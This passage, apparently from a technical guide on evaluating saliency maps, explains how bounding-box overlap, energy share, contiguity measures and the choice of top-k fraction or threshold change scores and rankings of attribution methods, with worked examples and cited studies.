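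Averaging raw overlap over images with different box sizes hides this. Suppose one method has a corrected overlap of 0.3 on every image, which means a raw overlap of 0.37 for the small box and 0.72 for the large one. Its raw overlap averages 0.65 on a dataset where 80% of the boxes are large. A better method, with a corrected overlap of 0.4 on every image, averages only 0.52 on a dataset where 80% of the boxes are small, so anyone comparing the two published averages would pick the worse method.

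When two methods run on the same images, they face the same chance level, so the comparison is safer. The correction can still change their order, because dividing by 1 − b gives more weight to images with large boxes. Suppose that half the boxes are small and half are large:

| Method | Small box | Large box | Average overlap | Average corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
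| B | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

A has the higher raw average, but B has the higher corrected average. I would not trust the corrected average more here, because a 0.01 difference in overlap counts 2.25 times as much for a large box as for a small one, even though large boxes are the easier test. Correcting the average overlap once, using the average b, avoids this problem and keeps A ahead. Reporting small and large boxes separately is better still, because readers can see that each method does better on one box size.

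### The bounding-box test of Schulz and colleagues

*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attribution method that adds noise inside the network and measures how much information from each region the prediction needs. The paper compared this method with existing ones in a test that several later papers copied. The test used 11,849 ImageNet validation images with bounding boxes covering less than 33% of the image. It set k to the number of pixels in the box, so the score is relevance rank accuracy.

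The table shows part of their results, with the corrected values calculated from the average chance level. The best competitor on ResNet-50 was Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a modified gradient. On VGG-16, it was a form of relevance propagation.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50, corrected | VGG-16, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
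| Plain gradient | 0.259 | 0.276 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.372 | 0.396 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.399 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Best competitor | 0.468 | 0.441 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| New method, best setting | 0.620 | 0.593 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The new method scored 0.152 higher than the next-best method on both networks. The row of random scores shows that an overlap of 0.26 is not far above chance.

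Schulz and colleagues were fairly generous to the competing methods. They tuned their own method on a different test, and they added a second version of relevance propagation because it did better on the boxes. But setting k to the area of the box gives higher scores to maps that fill a region than to maps that trace edges. They observe that their own maps highlight regions while those of some competitors highlight edges, so part of their method's lead may reflect the shape of the maps rather than how well each method finds the object.

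Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, followed the same procedure on more than 5,000 images. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 0.512, compared with 0.465 in *Restricting the Flow*. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.541, compared with 0.439, and so ranked above Grad-CAM instead of below it. The two papers used different images and software, and Deng and colleagues give no random baseline, so we can't tell how much of the rise comes from larger boxes. Their own new method scored highest, at 0.662. They didn't include the *Restricting the Flow* method, which had scored 0.620 in its own paper, so these scores don't establish which of the two methods is better.

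### Energy share

The energy share adds up the importance of cells instead of counting them. It is the total positive importance inside the box divided by the total positive importance in the whole image. Papers also call it the energy-based pointing game or relevance mass accuracy. A uniform map has an energy share of b, so the same correction for chance works here.

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, prefer the energy-based pointing game to IoU because it needs no threshold to separate important cells from unimportant ones and it preserves the cells' relative importance. Top-k overlap, by contrast, gives the highest cell and the k-th highest the same weight. Setting k to the area of the box avoids a free choice of threshold, but the size of the annotator's box then determines how much of the map counts.

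Schulz and colleagues considered energy share but rejected it because a few pixels with extreme scores can dominate the sum. On ResNet-50, plain gradients had the highest energy share of any method, but the lowest top-k overlap of any except random scores. To see how extreme scores can have this effect, suppose a grid has 100 cells, 10 of them inside the box, and one cell has the value 1,000 while the rest have the value 1. The energy share is 0.92 if the extreme cell is inside the box and 0.01 if it is outside. Top-10 overlap, with ties broken at random, averages 0.18 in the first case and 0.09 in the second, which better describes a map that is uniform except for one cell.

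Karimzadeh and colleagues reported both scores in 2025, with k set to the size of the annotation. These are their results for DINO on 100 ImageNet photographs:

| Method | Top-k overlap | Energy share | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth Mask | 0.616 | 0.758 | 0.910 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.610 | 0.633 | 0.589 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.610 | 0.637 | 0.571 |
| Extremal Contour | 0.601 | 0.814 | 0.899 |
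| Grad-CAM++ | 0.551 | 0.584 | 0.636 |

The contour method ranks first on energy share and fourth on overlap. The two methods with high Gini coefficients gain most when energy share replaces overlap, probably because their masks are small. If a mask covers 4 of the 16 cells in a box and everything else is zero, its energy share is 1. Its top-16 overlap on the 8×8 grid is only 0.40, because the other twelve places go to cells with no importance. Overlap with k equal to the box area penalises a map for covering only part of the object, while energy share does not. Both behaviours are acceptable, but reporting only one measure can make a compact method look much better or slightly worse than its competitors. Without a random baseline, readers also can't tell how much of an overlap of 0.6 is due to chance.

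Keeping every positive cell, instead of the top k, is a poor compromise. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) compared eight methods on 1,500 images, using energy share and a score based on the overlap between the box and all pixels with positive attributions. Replacing an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one raised the energy share of Integrated Gradients from 0.50 to 0.65, but its overlap score went from 0.34 to 0.33. Most of the other overlap scores were also between 0.33 and 0.35. If the score is an IoU, a map with random signs, where about half the pixels are positive, would get about 0.33 for a box covering half the image. These overlap scores may therefore be no better than chance, but the paper doesn't give the average box size needed to check.

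An older measure, from *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), accounts for box size by dividing the average importance per pixel outside the box by the average inside it. A uniform map gets a ratio of 1 for any box, and lower values mean more focus on the object. With an energy share of 0.64, the ratio is 0.06 for a box covering 10% of the image and 0.84 for a box covering 60%. The paper uses the ratio to measure how much a classifier relies on context, not to rank attribution methods.

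### What a rectangle gets wrong

The background in the corners of a box is tolerable for rounded objects, since an ellipse that touches all four sides fills 79% of the box, but thin diagonal objects fill much less. *Analyzing Classifiers* gives the example of an aeroplane photographed during take-off. A bar ten times as long as it is wide, tilted by 45 degrees, fills only 17% of its box. A map that highlights exactly the bar has an energy share of 1. But if the box covers 10% of the image and k equals the box's area, the map's overlap is only about 0.24, because most of the top k cells must come from outside the bar. To score 1, a map would also have to highlight the background in the corners of the box.

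When a photograph contains several objects of the same class, Rao and colleagues combine the objects' boxes into one target, and Karimzadeh and colleagues also merge multiple annotations. If the annotator drew a box around only one of two dogs, a map that highlights both will score lower because the pixels on the second dog fall outside the box. Wang and colleagues found many ImageNet boxes that missed relevant objects or were too large to capture only the relevant features.

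Segmentation masks exclude the background that a box includes, though they take much more work to produce. Rao and colleagues used them to measure how much of the importance inside each box fell on the object itself. They had trained classifiers with an extra objective that pushed saliency into the annotated boxes. One version maximised energy share, and another rewarded maps that fill the box evenly. The even-filling objective gave the best IoU with the boxes, but the energy objective put a larger share of the importance inside the box on the object for every model they tested.

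They also enlarged the training boxes by up to 50%. This hardly affected the models trained with the energy objective, but clearly worsened the results of the even-filling objective. Energy share doesn't require a map to cover the whole box, so extra background does less damage.

Researchers don't always use the full detail of the masks they have. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of 13 attribution methods on 8 networks, uses 1,000 images with segmentation masks but converts each mask to a tight bounding box for its pointing game. A saliency maximum on the grass between a horse's legs would therefore count as a hit.

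Masks don't remove the effect of object size either. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* tests a model that answers questions about simple objects in computer-generated scenes, where the exact outline of every object is known. Across all correctly answered questions, relevance propagation had an average relevance rank accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.52 for Guided Grad-CAM. Among those with targets larger than 1,000 pixels, the scores were 0.73 and 0.68. The gap shrank from 0.20 to 0.05, so most of the apparent advantage of relevance propagation came from small objects.

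## How spatial contiguity is measured

Contiguity has no standard definition. Papers use at least five measures of whether a map's important cells lie together, and two of them can give completely different results for the same map.

A small example shows how they differ. Two maps each have eight selected cells on an 8×8 grid. In one map the cells form a 2×4 block, and in the other they form four separate pairs, one near each corner.

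### Touching cells and connected components

The simplest measure, used in the earlier examples, is the neighbour share, which is the fraction of selected cells that touch another selected cell. The strictest version counts only the cells above, below, left and right as touching. Trędowicz and colleagues use the neighbour share on video frames, with the top sixteenth of cells selected. Their definition doesn't specify which cells count as neighbours, but their random control scores 0.21, which is what four neighbours within a frame would give on their 14×14 grid. Eight neighbours would give about 0.37.

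The block and the four pairs both have a neighbour share of 1, because a cell needs only one neighbour to count. The measure therefore detects isolated cells but does not distinguish one region from many small ones.

Counting connected components does separate the two maps. A connected component is a group of selected cells in which every cell can be reached from every other through touching selected cells. The usual way to find the components is a flood fill:

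1. Find a selected cell that has no label yet, give it a new label and put it on a list.
2. Take a cell off the list. Give the same label to each of its neighbours that is selected and unlabelled, and add those neighbours to the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until the list is empty. The component is now complete.
4. Return to step 1, and stop when every selected cell has a label.

The number of labels equals the number of components. In the map with four pairs, the program copies the first cell's label to the other cell in its pair, empties the list, and moves on to the next pair. It finishes with four labels, compared with one for the block. The program adds each selected cell to the list only once, so the method is fast even on a full-size image.

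Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, count components in attention maps, which show how strongly a model draws on each patch of an image while answering a question about it. They select the patches that hold the top 30% of the attention, rather than a fixed number of patches, and subtract one from the count so that a single region scores 0. The count partly reflects concentration, because a concentrated map has fewer selected patches and there can't be more components than patches. The earlier map with four tens and sixty ones would have only three selected cells, while a nearly uniform map would have about twenty.

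They repeated their analysis with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, and their correlations changed by at most 0.01. If distances are measured in grid steps, DBSCAN with their settings joins diagonal neighbours and ignores groups of fewer than three cells, so it would find no clusters in the map with four pairs.

The flood fill also gives the size of each component, so one can divide the size of the largest component by the number of selected cells. The result is 1 for the block and 0.25 for the pairs. This measure is less affected by stray cells than the component count is. A block of seven cells plus one stray cell makes two components, as do two groups of four, but the largest component contains 88% of the selected cells in the first case and 50% in the second.

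*SSplain* (2025) uses a variant for images of the retina, where blood vessels should appear as unbroken lines. The procedure reveals an image's pixels in steps and, at each step, divides the size of the largest component of the vessel structure by the size of the largest component in the full image. The ratio reaches 1 once the whole image is visible, whatever the order of the pixels, so it is only useful for comparing maps at the same step.

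### The smallest enclosing box

Another measure is the area of the smallest grid-aligned rectangle that encloses every selected cell, where a smaller area is better. The area is 8 cells for the block and 36 for the pairs.

A single stray cell can greatly enlarge the bounding box. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) avoids this by drawing the box around only the largest connected component, though it uses the box to locate objects rather than to measure contiguity.

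The DFKI catalogue traces the box measure to Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, but their original test also involved the model. They rescaled each map to between 0 and 1, applied thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and drew the tightest box around what remained at each threshold. They then blurred the image inside each box and measured how far the class score fell. A map's result was the smallest box for which blurring reduced the score by a given amount, such as 90%.

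The blurring step makes the measure partly a test of faithfulness. Blurring an irrelevant corner hardly changes the prediction, so a map that highlights only a tiny blob there fails. Without this step, the same map gets an excellent score, because the measure then depends only on how compact the highlighted region is.

*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) crops the image to the box drawn from the saliency map and classifies the crop. The score is essentially the logarithm of the box's share of the image minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the class, so lower is better. Boxes from plain gradients scored 0.451, compared with 0.645 for a fixed box at the centre of every image and 0.284 for the annotators' boxes. *Improving the trustworthiness of image classification models by utilizing bounding-box annotations* (2021) uses the same score to measure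 how interpretable the gradient maps of bird classifiers are.

### Differences between neighbouring cells

All the measures so far need a threshold or a top-k fraction. Saifullah, Mercier and colleagues (2024), in *The privacy-explainability trade-off*, avoid both by adding up the absolute differences between horizontally and vertically neighbouring cells. Lower totals mean a smoother map. They call the measure Continuity, but it is unrelated to the Co-12 property of that name.

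If selected cells have the value 1 and all others 0, the sum is the length of the border around the selected regions, which is 12 for the block and 24 for the pairs. Saifullah and colleagues first rescale every map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because otherwise doubling a map's values would double its sum. After rescaling, the sums are 36 for the block and 73 for the pairs.

The word "smooth" is slightly misleading here, because a sharp edge adds no more to the unscaled sum than a gradual slope. Along a row of cells, a rise from 0 to 1 adds 1 whether it happens in one step or over ten. The rescaling also gives better scores to concentrated maps. A map with a single bright cell away from the edge of the grid scores 32, slightly better than the block of eight.

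Compressed file size is a less common alternative that also needs no threshold. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) converts each map to a greyscale image, saves it as a JPEG and divides the compressed size by the raw size. JPEG compresses large even areas better than fine speckle. The paper groups this ratio with the Gini coefficient as a concentration measure, but unlike the coefficient, the ratio depends on where the cells lie.

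### The measures side by side

The table adds three more arrangements of eight selected cells. It counts only horizontal and vertical neighbours, and the summed differences are before rescaling.

| Selected cells | Neighbour share | Components | Share in largest component | Enclosing box | Summed differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×4 block | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| Four separate pairs | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 36 | 24 |
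| Seven in a block, one stray cell | 0.88 | 2 | 0.88 | 36 | 16 |
| One full row of the grid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| Diagonal from corner to corner | 0 | 8 | 0.13 | 64 | 28 |

The neighbour share ranks the four pairs as more contiguous than the block with a stray cell. The component count, the largest component and the summed differences rank the block higher, and the enclosing box ranks the two equally. When a paper reports "contiguity" without defining it, the term could refer to any of these measures.

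The diagonal gets the worst score in every column, though a viewer would see a single line. Under the 4-neighbour rule, cells that meet only at a corner don't count as touching. Under the 8-neighbour rule they do, so the diagonal becomes one component with a neighbour share of 1. The box and the summed differences don't depend on the neighbour rule.

The 8-neighbour rule can also give odd results. If the selected cells are the black squares of a chessboard, the 4-neighbour rule gives 32 components and a neighbour share of 0, while the 8-neighbour rule gives one component and a share of 1. Switching from four neighbours to eight can raise the neighbour share but never lower it, and can lower the component count but never raise it, so scores under different rules aren't comparable. Mann and colleagues say they use four neighbours. Four is probably the safer default for speckled maps, but eight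 makes more sense where thin diagonal structures matter.

### What contiguity rewards and punishes

All these measures favour a single compact region. This suits a photograph of one dog on a lawn if the classifier relies on the dog, but a correct map can score badly in several common situations.

In a photograph with two dogs, a map that highlights both has at least two components and a large enclosing box, so it would score worse than a map that misses one dog entirely. The same can happen with a single animal. Fong and Vedaldi compared the importance of eyes and feet in 3,558 photographs from 76 classes of animal, and in every class the eyes were more important on average. A map that correctly highlights only the two eyes has two components. Of the five measures, only the neighbour share can still give such maps a perfect score.

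Thin structures such as cables, poles and blood vessels have long borders for their area, which raises the summed differences. They also break easily. Removing one cell from the middle of the full row in the table splits it, and the largest component's share falls from 1 to 4/7, or 0.57. Removing any single cell from the 2×4 block leaves the rest connected. A thin vessel can still score well on the component measure in *SSplain* if it has no gaps.

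Evidence can also be a texture that covers the whole image. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built classifiers to recognise AI-generated photographs in product reviews. They point out that the signs of generation are spread over the frame instead of forming a compact object. Their best early classifier scored 0.9999 out of 1 on a measure of precision and recall. After they converted the generated images to the file format of the real ones, it scored 0.7254, so it had mostly learned to recognise file formats. Traces of a file format can appear anywhere in a picture, so a faithful map for that classifier would be unlikely to form one region, and a neat patch on the product would be misleading.

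### Methods that are smooth by construction

Some attribution methods produce contiguous maps for almost any model and image, because smoothness is part of their design.

Once Grad-CAM's coarse grid is enlarged to image size, each cell covers a large square of pixels. LIME scores superpixels, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels. If the selection consists of whole superpixels, its neighbour share at pixel level is 1 even when the superpixels' scores are random.

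Fong and Vedaldi's own method searches for a mask that hides as little of the image as possible while making the class score collapse. Several of its steps favour smooth masks:

- The search starts from a disc at the centre of the image, the smallest that lowers the score by 99%.
- The mask has only 28×28 cells, which the method enlarges eightfold and blurs.
- A penalty on the differences between neighbouring cells discourages rough masks.

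The penalty closely resembles the sum that Saifullah and colleagues use as a score, except that it raises the differences to the third power. A method that uses this penalty therefore has an advantage on that score, regardless of how good its explanations are.

Fong and Vedaldi made these choices because, without them, the search can find masks that exploit quirks of the network rather than removing evidence. One such mask added swirls around the rim of a cup, and another put sharp marks in the sky instead of deleting a pole. Smoothness can therefore make a map more faithful. But their method failed to highlight very small objects, which they attribute to the penalties on the mask's size and roughness.

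A smoothing step can also be less obvious. The video method of Trędowicz and colleagues includes a correction for a layer that mixes neighbouring patches. The correction shares each patch's score among a few patches in the same frame. This is a kind of moving average, so it should make neighbouring scores more alike and probably raises contiguity. It is meant to assign credit to the right patches, and the researchers found that widening the average further made the maps less faithful.

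Plain gradients have the opposite problem. Saifullah and colleagues describe gradient-based maps as noisier by design. To reduce the effect of this noise, they blur all maps before comparing them with annotated regions, but their Continuity measure does not include this blurring. When an occlusion map ranks above a gradient map on Continuity, part of the difference comes from the size of the patch that occlusion slides across the image.

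A comparison of contiguity scores is more informative when the saliency method stays the same and only the model changes, because the method's built-in smoothness then affects both models' maps. However, a method that forces every map into one region will hide any difference in contiguity between the models.

### The case for readability

The usual argument for contiguity is that people find connected regions easier to read. Saifullah and colleagues write that people struggle to interpret information that is both high-dimensional and scattered, and according to the DFKI catalogue, information in a small, connected region is easier to interpret. This is plausible, since someone can describe one highlighted region in a few words ("the beak") but not two hundred separate pixels.

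These statements are more confident than the evidence justifies. Saifullah and colleagues used computed measures instead of studies with people, which are laborious and need domain experts, so their results can't show whether readers benefit.

*Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) comes closer. Participants compared saliency maps with a reference, and their explanations showed that overlap with the reference mattered most, but the compactness of the highlighted regions was also important. However, these maps predicted where people look in a picture rather than explaining a model, and judging whether two maps look alike is a different task from learning something from one of them.

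In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) asked people whether saliency maps for image classifiers were well aligned with an object. People were more likely to say yes when the map was nearly binary, with most values either high or low, and they accepted maps that covered too much of the object more readily than maps that covered too little. Neither finding is about contiguity. The study had little chance of detecting an effect of contiguity because all the maps came from Grad-CAM, which rarely produces scattered pixels.

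The student ratings that favoured Bhusal and colleagues' model with blurred feature maps are probably the most relevant evidence for images, but the maps differed in more than contiguity. It is also unclear how much there is to gain from contiguity, since Gomez and colleagues noted in 2022 that user studies seemed to show that saliency maps do little to help people understand a model.

Researchers who explain text classifiers have examined the question more directly, because they can highlight either the k highest-scoring words or a single unbroken passage. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) tests the hypothesis that people prefer unbroken passages. Its user study measures separately how readable people find the highlighted words and whether they can predict the correct label from those words alone.

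Requiring the highlighted words to form one unbroken passage can leave out useful words. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) trained classifiers on only the highlighted words and found that this requirement lowered accuracy for most attribution methods. Integrated Gradients was an exception, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 69.1 to 87.0 in a test on Yelp reviews with a model trained on film reviews. One possible reason is that its highest-scoring words were scattered and noisy, and the passage added useful words around them. Requiring contiguity may therefore help a noisy method but remove useful information from a better one.

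## How the choice of top-k fraction changes the scores

Top-k overlap and contiguity are computed from only the k highest-scoring cells, so both change with k. The Gini coefficient uses every cell, so it does not depend on k. Papers set k in at least five ways, and switching between two reasonable choices can reverse the ranking of two saliency methods.

### Rules for setting k

The simplest rule is to select a fixed fraction of each map's cells. Trędowicz and colleagues use the top sixteenth to measure contiguity and the top quarter to measure overlap with bounding boxes. Each measure therefore uses the same number of cells from every map, whatever the size of the object.

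For heart recordings, Suh and colleagues set k to the number of cells in the annotated region. This choice makes a perfect score possible on every image, but k then varies with the size of the object.

One can also keep the cells with the highest importance until they hold a given share of the total, as Mann and colleagues do when they count connected components.

A threshold on normalised values keeps every cell above a set point in the map's range. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.2 as the usual threshold in weakly supervised localisation, which is finding objects with a model trained only on image labels, without boxes. This rule is sensitive to outliers. If a map's highest value is 10, a threshold of 0.2 of the maximum keeps all cells above 2. One stray cell with a value of 100 would raise the cut-off to 20, and only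 that cell would be kept. With a fixed k, the stray cell would take up only one of the k places.

Finally, researchers can tune the threshold on a separate set of images, as Rao and colleagues did for their IoU scores. Tuning can adapt the threshold to the maps, but it requires extra annotated images. If each method gets its own threshold, the methods select different numbers of cells, which makes their contiguity scores hard to compare.

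The table shows four of these rules applied to the earlier 8×8 map, in which four cells have the value 10 and the other sixty have the value 1. The bounding box covers 16 cells.

| Rule | Cells selected | Share of importance they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% of cells | 19 | 55% |
| Box area | 16 | 52% |
| Top 30% of importance | 3 | 30% |
| At least half of the maximum | 4 | 40% |

"The top 30%" can therefore mean 19 cells or 3. The gap is smaller in less concentrated maps, but it remains even in noise. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the top 30% of cells hold 51% of the importance, and the top 30% of the importance lies in 16% of the cells. Mann and colleagues seem to use the phrase in both senses. They count components among the patches that hold the top 30% of attention, but when they mask the "top-30%" patches to measure the drop in accuracy, the percentage appears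 to refer to the number of patches. If so, they masked a different set of patches from the one in which they counted components.

Researchers who explain text classifiers have proposed setting k separately for each map, based on its scores. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) shows that k affects the agreement between two methods, and that the effect differs from method to method. Agreement generally rises as k approaches the length of the sentence, since two selections that include nearly every word must be nearly the same. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) adds that too low a k leaves out important words. Its version of the dynamic rule selects words that score higher than both their neighbours and the average.

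This rule would not work for contiguity. Two neighbouring cells can't each score higher than the other, so no two selected cells would touch, and every map would have a contiguity of 0.

### The highest possible score

Suppose the box contains B cells and h of the k selected cells lie inside it. Since h can't exceed k or B, precision (h/k) is at most B/k when k is larger than B, and recall (h/B) is at most k/B when k is smaller than B. IoU is at most the smaller of k and B divided by the larger.

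With a fixed top-k fraction of 20%, even a perfect map has a precision of 0.25 for a box covering 5% of the image and 0.50 for a box covering 10%. For a box covering 40%, precision can reach 1 but recall can't exceed 0.50. The same method will therefore have different average scores on a dataset of small objects than on a dataset of large ones, even if its maps are perfect on both.

The ceiling also affects the correction for chance, which earlier took 1 as the best possible score. If a box covers 10% of the image and the top 20% of cells have an overlap of 0.45, that formula gives only 0.39. Replacing 1 with the ceiling of 0.50 gives (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.88, because the map's overlap is close to the highest possible at this k.

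A published IoU is easier to interpret alongside the highest IoU that the chosen fraction allows. Trędowicz and colleagues compared the top quarter of cells with the boxes in their videos, and the best IoU for their small model was 0.35. In their random control, 49% of the importance falls inside the boxes, so the boxes must cover about half the picture. The IoU of a 25% selection therefore can't be much above 0.25/0.49, or 0.51.

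### A reversal

The ranking of two methods can change with k even when the ceiling has no effect. Suppose a box covers 25% of the image. Method A puts its top 5% of cells entirely inside the box and ranks all other cells at random. Method B places 80% of its selected cells inside the box at every k until the box is full. Method A leads at k = 5% with an overlap of 100%, but its overlap falls to about 37% on average at k = 25%, where Method B still scores 80%.

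B's overlap is simply 0.80. For A, the top 5% use up a fifth of the box, so box cells make up 20/95, or 21%, of what remains. At a top-k fraction f above 5%, A's overlap is

[0.05 + 0.21 × (f − 0.05)] / f.

| Top-k fraction | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 6.7% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| 25% (box area) | 0.37 | 0.80 |
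| 50% | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A paper that selects the top 5% would correctly report that A is clearly better, and one that selects the top 20% would correctly report that B is about twice as good. Switching to recall or IoU doesn't resolve the disagreement, because at a fixed k both measures rank two maps of the same image in the same order as precision does.

The right value of k depends on how the map will be used. Method A is better if a reader will look only at a few highlighted spots, and method B is better if the map is meant to show the extent of the object. The bottom rows are of little use for judging either method, because B's score falls there only once every cell in the box has been selected, and at 100% every map gets the same score.

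### Contiguity by chance

The chance level of overlap is the same at every k, but the chance level of contiguity rises steeply. If a program selects a fraction f of the cells at random, each neighbour of a selected cell is unselected with probability 1 − f. All four are unselected with probability (1 − f)⁴, so away from the edges the expected contiguity is

1 − (1 − f)⁴.

With eight neighbours, the exponent is 8. The table also gives the approximate number of connected components that a random selection forms on a 14×14 grid under the 4-neighbour rule.

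| Top-k fraction | Contiguity, four neighbours | Contiguity, eight neighbours | Components on a 14×14 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 11 |
| 1/4 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 27 |
| 1/2 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 18 |

The random control of Trędowicz and colleagues scores 0.21 at one sixteenth, slightly below the 0.23 in the table, because patches at the edges of the grid have fewer neighbours. Of the 196 patches in each frame, 48 lie along an edge and have three neighbours, and the four in the corners have two. Averaging over all positions gives 0.213. Also counting the same patch in the previous and next frames as neighbours would give about 0.30, which doesn't match the reported 0.21.

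A contiguity of 0.75 is therefore much further above chance at some fractions than at others. Rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, it becomes 0.68 at one sixteenth and 0.21 at one quarter. If k is set to the box area, the chance level varies between images in the same dataset, from 0.19 for a box covering 5% of the image to 0.97 for a box covering 60%. The contiguity score would then partly measure object size.

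The component count expected by chance first rises with k and then falls. At low fractions, most selected cells are isolated, so selecting more cells adds components. At high fractions, additional cells mostly merge existing components.

Physicists call the point where one component takes over the percolation threshold. Suppose one starts at a selected cell and moves outwards through selected neighbours. Each new cell has three neighbours besides the one that led to it, so it leads to at most 3f further cells on average. If this number is well below 1, the component soon runs out of cells. In a denser selection, there is nearly always another cell to continue with, and separate components merge into one. On a very large grid, this happens at a fraction of about 59% with four neighbours and about 41% with eight. (The value 3f = 1 would suggest 33%, but paths on a grid often lead back to cells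 they have already reached.)

The change is more gradual on a small grid, but even there, nearly all the cells in a random selection of 70% belong to one component. At that fraction, the share of selected cells in the largest component hardly distinguishes a saliency map from noise. Fractions well below one quarter are more informative for contiguity measures.

### Ties in maps with many zeros

When a map has fewer non-zero cells than k, the remaining places go to cells tied at zero. Method A's scores above are exactly what a mask covering 5% of the image, all inside the box, would get from a program that breaks ties at random. If Method A produces such a mask, it doesn't rank cells, so its falling overlap at higher k can't be used to judge its ranking.

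Tie-breaking affects contiguity and overlap differently. The table extends the earlier example, in which the 8×8 map has four high cells in a central block and k = 16 leaves twelve places for tied cells.

| How the program fills the places | Cells selected | Overlap | Contiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| In reading order | 16 | 0.25 | 1 |
| At random, on average | 16 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Keeps every cell that equals or exceeds the 16th highest value | 64 | 0.25 | 1 |

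Keeping every value at or above the k-th is an easy mistake because it is a natural way to program a top-k selection, but here it selects the whole grid. Breaking ties in reading order selects a strip along the top of the image, which artificially raises contiguity.

Breaking ties at random is the fairest choice for overlap, but it lowers the contiguity of a tidy mask by adding scattered cells. It makes more sense to exclude zero-valued cells and report how many cells remain, even though the chance level is then lower than for a full selection.

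### Studies that varied the threshold

Choe and colleagues examined whether progress in weakly supervised localisation was real. The standard method, class activation mapping (CAM), thresholds an activation map and draws a box around the largest connected component. CAM often highlights only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a duck's face, so researchers later developed methods to spread the map over the whole object. Published scores rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on a bird dataset and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

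A threshold of 0.2 of the normalised range selects more cells in a spread-out map than in a peaked one, so it produces a larger box. The larger box can fit the duck better even if the peaked map would have produced an equally good box at a lower threshold. To remove this effect, Choe and colleagues computed the share of images with an IoU of at least 0.5 at every threshold and used the best threshold for each method. They also tuned every method's other settings on the same held-out images.

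Across three networks and three datasets, CAM then averaged 63.8%, and the five later methods ranged from 1.1 points below it to 0.2 points above. On one dataset, the score was average precision over pixels instead of the share of correct boxes. The differences between methods were small, and the methods' order changed from one dataset to another.

Besides thresholds, Choe and colleagues blame differences in training and in how much annotated data earlier papers used to choose their settings, and the experiment changed all of these at once. Their ImageNet curves are more direct evidence, because the methods peak at different thresholds but at similar heights.

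*A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) argues that choosing the best threshold overestimates performance, because someone using the method would have no bounding boxes to find that threshold with. It also reports that setting the threshold automatically underestimates performance. The IoU cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary too. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), an extended version of the work by Choe and colleagues, criticises their original score for testing only that level of precision. The revised score averages over cut-offs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

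*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) measured the IoU of seven attribution methods at different thresholds, using a network trained to recognise melanoma and 500 photographs of skin lesions with segmentation masks. Each map was first scaled to between 0 and 1. The table shows five of the methods, including XRAI, which scores whole regions of the image.

| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 |
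|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

LIME ranks fourth of the seven methods at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, although its own score never changes. This suggests that its maps contain almost only high and low values, so any threshold in between selects the same superpixels. The other methods lose cells as the threshold rises.

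This is a clear reversal, but it comes from one dataset and one network, and the abstract overstates it. Aksoy writes that the threshold can alter rankings by more than 200 percentage points. That figure compares the IoU of Integrated Gradients at two thresholds with its average over the whole range. Integrated Gradients ranks last at all three thresholds in the table.

### Curves over k

Plotting the scores at several values of k solves this problem, because nobody has to decide in advance which k is right. Fractions such as 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% are enough for most purposes, though the smallest may round to the same k on a coarse grid. Using several fractions takes little extra computation because the map needs sorting only once. Adding the chance level and the ceiling to the plot shows which parts of the curve are informative. For methods A and B, the plot would show two lines crossing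 near 6.7%.

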